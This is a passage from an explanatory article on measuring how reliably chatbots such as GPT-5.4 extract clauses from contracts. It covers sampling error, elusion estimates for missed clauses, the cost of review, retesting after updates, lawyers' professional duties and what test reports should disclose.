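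Onit's test, by Lincoln and colleagues, has 508 labels in 24 contracts, or about 21.2 per contract. With a correlation of 0.1, the sample is worth

$$\frac{508}{1 + 20.2 \times 0.1} \approx 168$$

independent answers. GPT-5.4 found 90.2% of the labelled items in that test. The margin of error on this figure is about 2.6 percentage points if the 508 answers are independent, and 4.5 points if they are worth only 168.

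The 0.1 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Correlation within each contract | Independent answers that 508 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 508 |
| 0.02 | 362 |
| 0.1 | 168 |
| 0.3 | 72 |
| 1 | 24 |

Tekin's results give a rough idea of the correlation in practice. The model reported a clause for 45.4% of the questions where the contract had none. Tekin repeatedly drew whole contracts at random and recalculated the score each time, which gave an interval of 43.3% to 47.9%. Treating the questions as independent would give about 43.6% to 47.2%. The difference implies a correlation of only about 0.02, though for one old model and one kind of error. Grouping can have a much larger effect, as Miller found for one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, so the questions were worth about 1,000 independent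 ones.

Bowyer and colleagues also show that the correction becomes unreliable with few contracts. Testing more contracts and asking fewer questions about each is better. At a correlation of 0.1, five fields from each of 100 contracts provide as much information as 357 independent answers, more than twice as much as Onit's 508 labels provide.

Asking the same questions again averages out some of the chatbot's own variation, but it doesn't add contracts to the sample. In Miller's example, asking every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

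### Estimating how many clauses the chatbot missed

Checking only the clauses that a chatbot reported can't show how many it missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that when any procedure selects items from a collection, checking the selected items puts no useful limit on what was left out, however many are checked. Somebody therefore also has to check a sample of what the chatbot didn't report.

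Lawyers face this problem in large lawsuits, where each side has to find the relevant documents among thousands or millions, usually with software, and then sample the documents that the software discarded. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

The same method works for "not found" answers. Suppose a company is up for sale, and its lawyers need every contract with a change-of-control clause, which may let the other party end the contract after the sale. A chatbot reports such a clause in 300 of 1,000 contracts and none in the other 700. The lawyers read all 300 and confirm 285. They then read a random 200 of the 700 and find four clauses that the chatbot missed.

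| Chatbot's answer | Contracts | Read by lawyers | Contain the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause reported | 300 | 300 | 285 |
| None reported | 700 | 200 | 4 |

Elusion is 4/200, or 2%. Applied to all 700 contracts, that comes to about 14 missed clauses:

$$\text{Recall} \approx \frac{285}{285 + 700 \times \frac{4}{200}} = \frac{285}{299} \approx 95\%$$

Four is a small count, so the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.55% to 5.0%, or about 4 to 35 missed clauses, which puts recall between roughly 89% and 99%. The lawyers can add the four clauses to their list at once, but about ten more probably remain in the 500 contracts that nobody has read.

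Finding nothing in a small sample can be badly misleading. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes a search that finds 1,000 relevant documents but leaves 3,000 more among the 100,000 it discards, a recall of only 25%. A checker who reads 100 of the discarded documents has about a 5% chance of finding no relevant ones and concluding that recall is perfect. Webber adds that people who test their own searches this way have an incentive to keep the sample small.

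For a rare clause, low elusion can hide low recall. If ten contracts in 1,000 provide for source code escrow and the chatbot misses five, it has missed a clause in only 0.5% of the contracts, but those are half of all the escrow clauses. Litigation lawyers came to favour samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises describing samples by such a margin of error, because it implies that the estimate of recall is equally precise.

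A team can work out in advance how many contracts to read. To be 95% confident that the chatbot missed fewer than seven clauses among the 700, the lawyers would have to read about 240 contracts and find no missed clauses. If they find any, they have to read more contracts or accept a weaker conclusion.

The lawyers might make the sample more efficient by using a keyword search to split the 700 contracts into those that contain words such as "merger" or "change in control" and those that don't, then reading a larger share of the first group. They would need to estimate the missed clauses in each group separately and add the two estimates. They should settle this plan before reading any contracts. If they improve the prompt after seeing the four missed clauses, they need a fresh sample to test the new prompt.

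### Comparing the cost of checking with the cost of an error

Checking an answer is worthwhile if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Let *r* be the cost of checking one answer, *L* the average loss from a wrong answer that nobody catches, and *c* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches, which is less than 1 because reviewers tend to trust confident answers. Checking pays when the error rate *p* is above a break-even point:

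$$p > \frac{r}{c \times L}$$

The table applies this rule to two fields. The costs are invented, with a reviewer's time at $2 a minute.

| | Governing law | Liability cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking one answer | $2 | $16 |
| Average loss from an uncaught error | $50 | $20,000 |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 90% | 80% |
| Break-even error rate | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Error-free test answers needed to justify not checking | About 70 | About 3,000 |

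A governing-law clause usually takes a minute to check, and a wrong entry often does little harm because a lawyer preparing a lawsuit will open the contract anyway. A liability cap takes longer because of its exceptions and cross-references, and an error can affect a settlement or an insurance policy. Few teams will ever collect 3,000 error-free answers, so they should review every liability cap, even after a perfect test on several hundred contracts.

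In Onit's test, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.923 on governing law and 0.720 on limitations of liability. The five general models ranged from 0.684 to 0.933 on limitations of liability, so the choice of model matters more for that field. Even the top score does not justify skipping review, because Onit accepted any answer that overlapped with the text the lawyers had marked. An answer that left out a carve-out could therefore pass.

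The team can then compare each field's break-even rate with the upper limit from its test:

| Test result | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The upper limit is far below break-even | Accept unread | Governing law after 300 answers without an error (upper limit 1.0%) |
| The upper limit is below break-even, but a modest rise would cross it | Spot-check regularly | Governing law after 100 answers without an error (upper limit 3.0%) |
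| The upper limit is above break-even | Review in full | Liability cap |

A field can move up the table as the team reviews more of its answers. Reviewers miss some errors, so the team should estimate the total by dividing the number of errors found by the share reviewers usually catch.

The loss from an error also varies between contracts. A wrong liability cap matters much less in a $5,000 software subscription than in a $50 million outsourcing deal, and a single average would hide this. The team can set a contract value above which a person always reviews the field. It should also recalculate the loss when the company starts using a field differently. If a new state law requires the company to amend every contract governed by that state's law, governing law is no longer a low-risk field.

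Missed and invented clauses need separate calculations, because checking a "not found" answer can mean reading the whole contract instead of one quoted passage. In the change-of-control example, reading the remaining 500 contracts at $20 each would cost $10,000. If they contain about ten missed clauses and the lawyers catch 90% of them, each clause found costs about $1,100. That is worth paying before a sale if one clause could let a major customer leave, but probably not for a routine inventory of contracts. Because the number of missed clauses is uncertain, so is the cost of finding each one. If there are 30, it would be less than $400.

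### When to test again

Any change to the set-up, such as a new model version or prompt, can affect fields that had been reliable. After each change, the team should rerun the old test contracts and compare the old and new answers pair by pair, as Miller recommends.

Suppose the old version was wrong on 10 of 200 contracts and the new one is wrong on 20 of the same contracts. If you treat the results as two separate samples, the error rates of 5% and 10% are just close enough that the difference could be chance. But if the new version corrected two old errors and made 12 new ones, the evidence that it is worse is stronger. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.3% of the time.

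Some differences between runs are random. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, reports that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Running the old version twice before an update shows how much variation to expect. The team should also save the old version's answers, since the chatbot's maker may withdraw that version.

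A new type of contract needs a fresh test sample. Even for familiar types, the test set becomes less informative as the team adjusts its prompts to it, so the team should replace some old contracts with recent ones at each retest.

Regular spot checks can catch unannounced changes, but small checks often miss them. If the usual error rate is 2%, a monthly check of 50 answers will find four or more errors less than 2% of the time, so four is a reasonable signal to stop and investigate. But if the rate triples to 6%, the check will find four or more in only about 35% of months. A field where a tripled rate would be expensive needs a larger sample.

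### What professional rules require of lawyers

Lawyers who use a chatbot's extractions remain responsible for the work. In the United States, most discussion starts from Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. ABA opinions are influential but advisory, and each state sets its own rules.

Under the ABA's opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to review them all manually if the lawyer first tested the tool on a smaller subset and found the summaries accurate. The ABA also advised that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. The Mississippi Bar repeated that wording in its Opinion 267.

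*American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (National Law Review, 2026) objects to both points. It argues that good experience with last month's version is weak evidence about this month's, and that the contract example leaves out how risky the matter is, whether the subset is representative and how much harm a missed clause would do. The article accepts subset tests for a limited first pass if they are recent and use the same tool and the same kind of documents. The criticism is fair, and sampling error strengthens it. A lawyer who tests 20 contracts and finds no errors can rule out only error rates above about 14%.

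The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version, is stricter. Lawyers must review, verify and correct AI output, and apply their own judgment to all the output they use in legal services rather than only checking for fabrications. Taken literally, that leaves little room for accepting answers unread, though the guidance doesn't discuss sampling. Lawyers must also reassess a system when they use it for new tasks, and periodically because updates can change it. They may bill clients for the time they actually spend reviewing output.

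A New York court rule in force since 1 June 2026 requires lawyers who use AI for court papers to check independently that nothing in them is fabricated. The rule covers only court papers, but the New York State Bar Association suggests that litigators consider whether their other work deserves similar care. On 31 October the association approved the *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work and on supervising vendors and automated systems. *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026) reports that one stated aim is for humans to keep making legal decisions.

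Florida may go further on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a draft opinion under which agents should never do work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The Florida Bar had not adopted it as of early December 2026. Such a rule would probably let an agent copy out a notice period, but probably not choose between two readings of an ambiguous termination clause.

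Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, considers the guidance from bar associations generally sound but argues that it assumes committees and technical staff that most practices lack. A lawyer who works alone can still run a basic test. Checking 70 governing-law answers at a minute each takes little more than an hour.

These duties apply to lawyers. A manager who reads contracts without a lawyer isn't bound by them, but the company still bears the loss if a chatbot's answer is wrong.

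### What a test report should disclose

A reader should be able to tell from a test report what the team tested, how uncertain the results are and who stood to gain from them. Miller recommends giving the number of questions, the number of groups they came from and the standard error. A report on contract extraction should also state:

- the chatbot's exact version, the test date, the prompt and settings, and whether the chatbot received whole contracts with their amendments
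- where the contracts came from, how the team chose them, and how many had and lacked each clause
- who made the answer key, how often they agreed, and what they corrected afterwards
- the field definitions and the matching rule
- for each field, the numbers of clauses found, missed, invented and correctly reported absent, along with the number of content errors
- how many times the team ran the test, and how much the answers varied
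- any changes the team made after seeing results
- who paid for the test, and whether they sell one of the products

Tekin's study is a good model for reporting less flattering details. It discloses that someone had opened the test file at an earlier stage, and its predictions are public, so other people can rescore them.

For a single field, the results can fit in a short paragraph. The change-of-control search might read:

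> We used the chatbot to search 1,000 contracts for a clause, with one answer per contract. It reported the clause in 300 contracts, and lawyers read all 300 and confirmed 285 (precision 95%). Lawyers also read a random 200 of the 700 contracts where it reported none, and found four missed clauses. Estimated recall is 95% (95% confidence interval 89% to 99%). We added the four clauses to the list. About ten more probably remain in the 500 contracts nobody has read.
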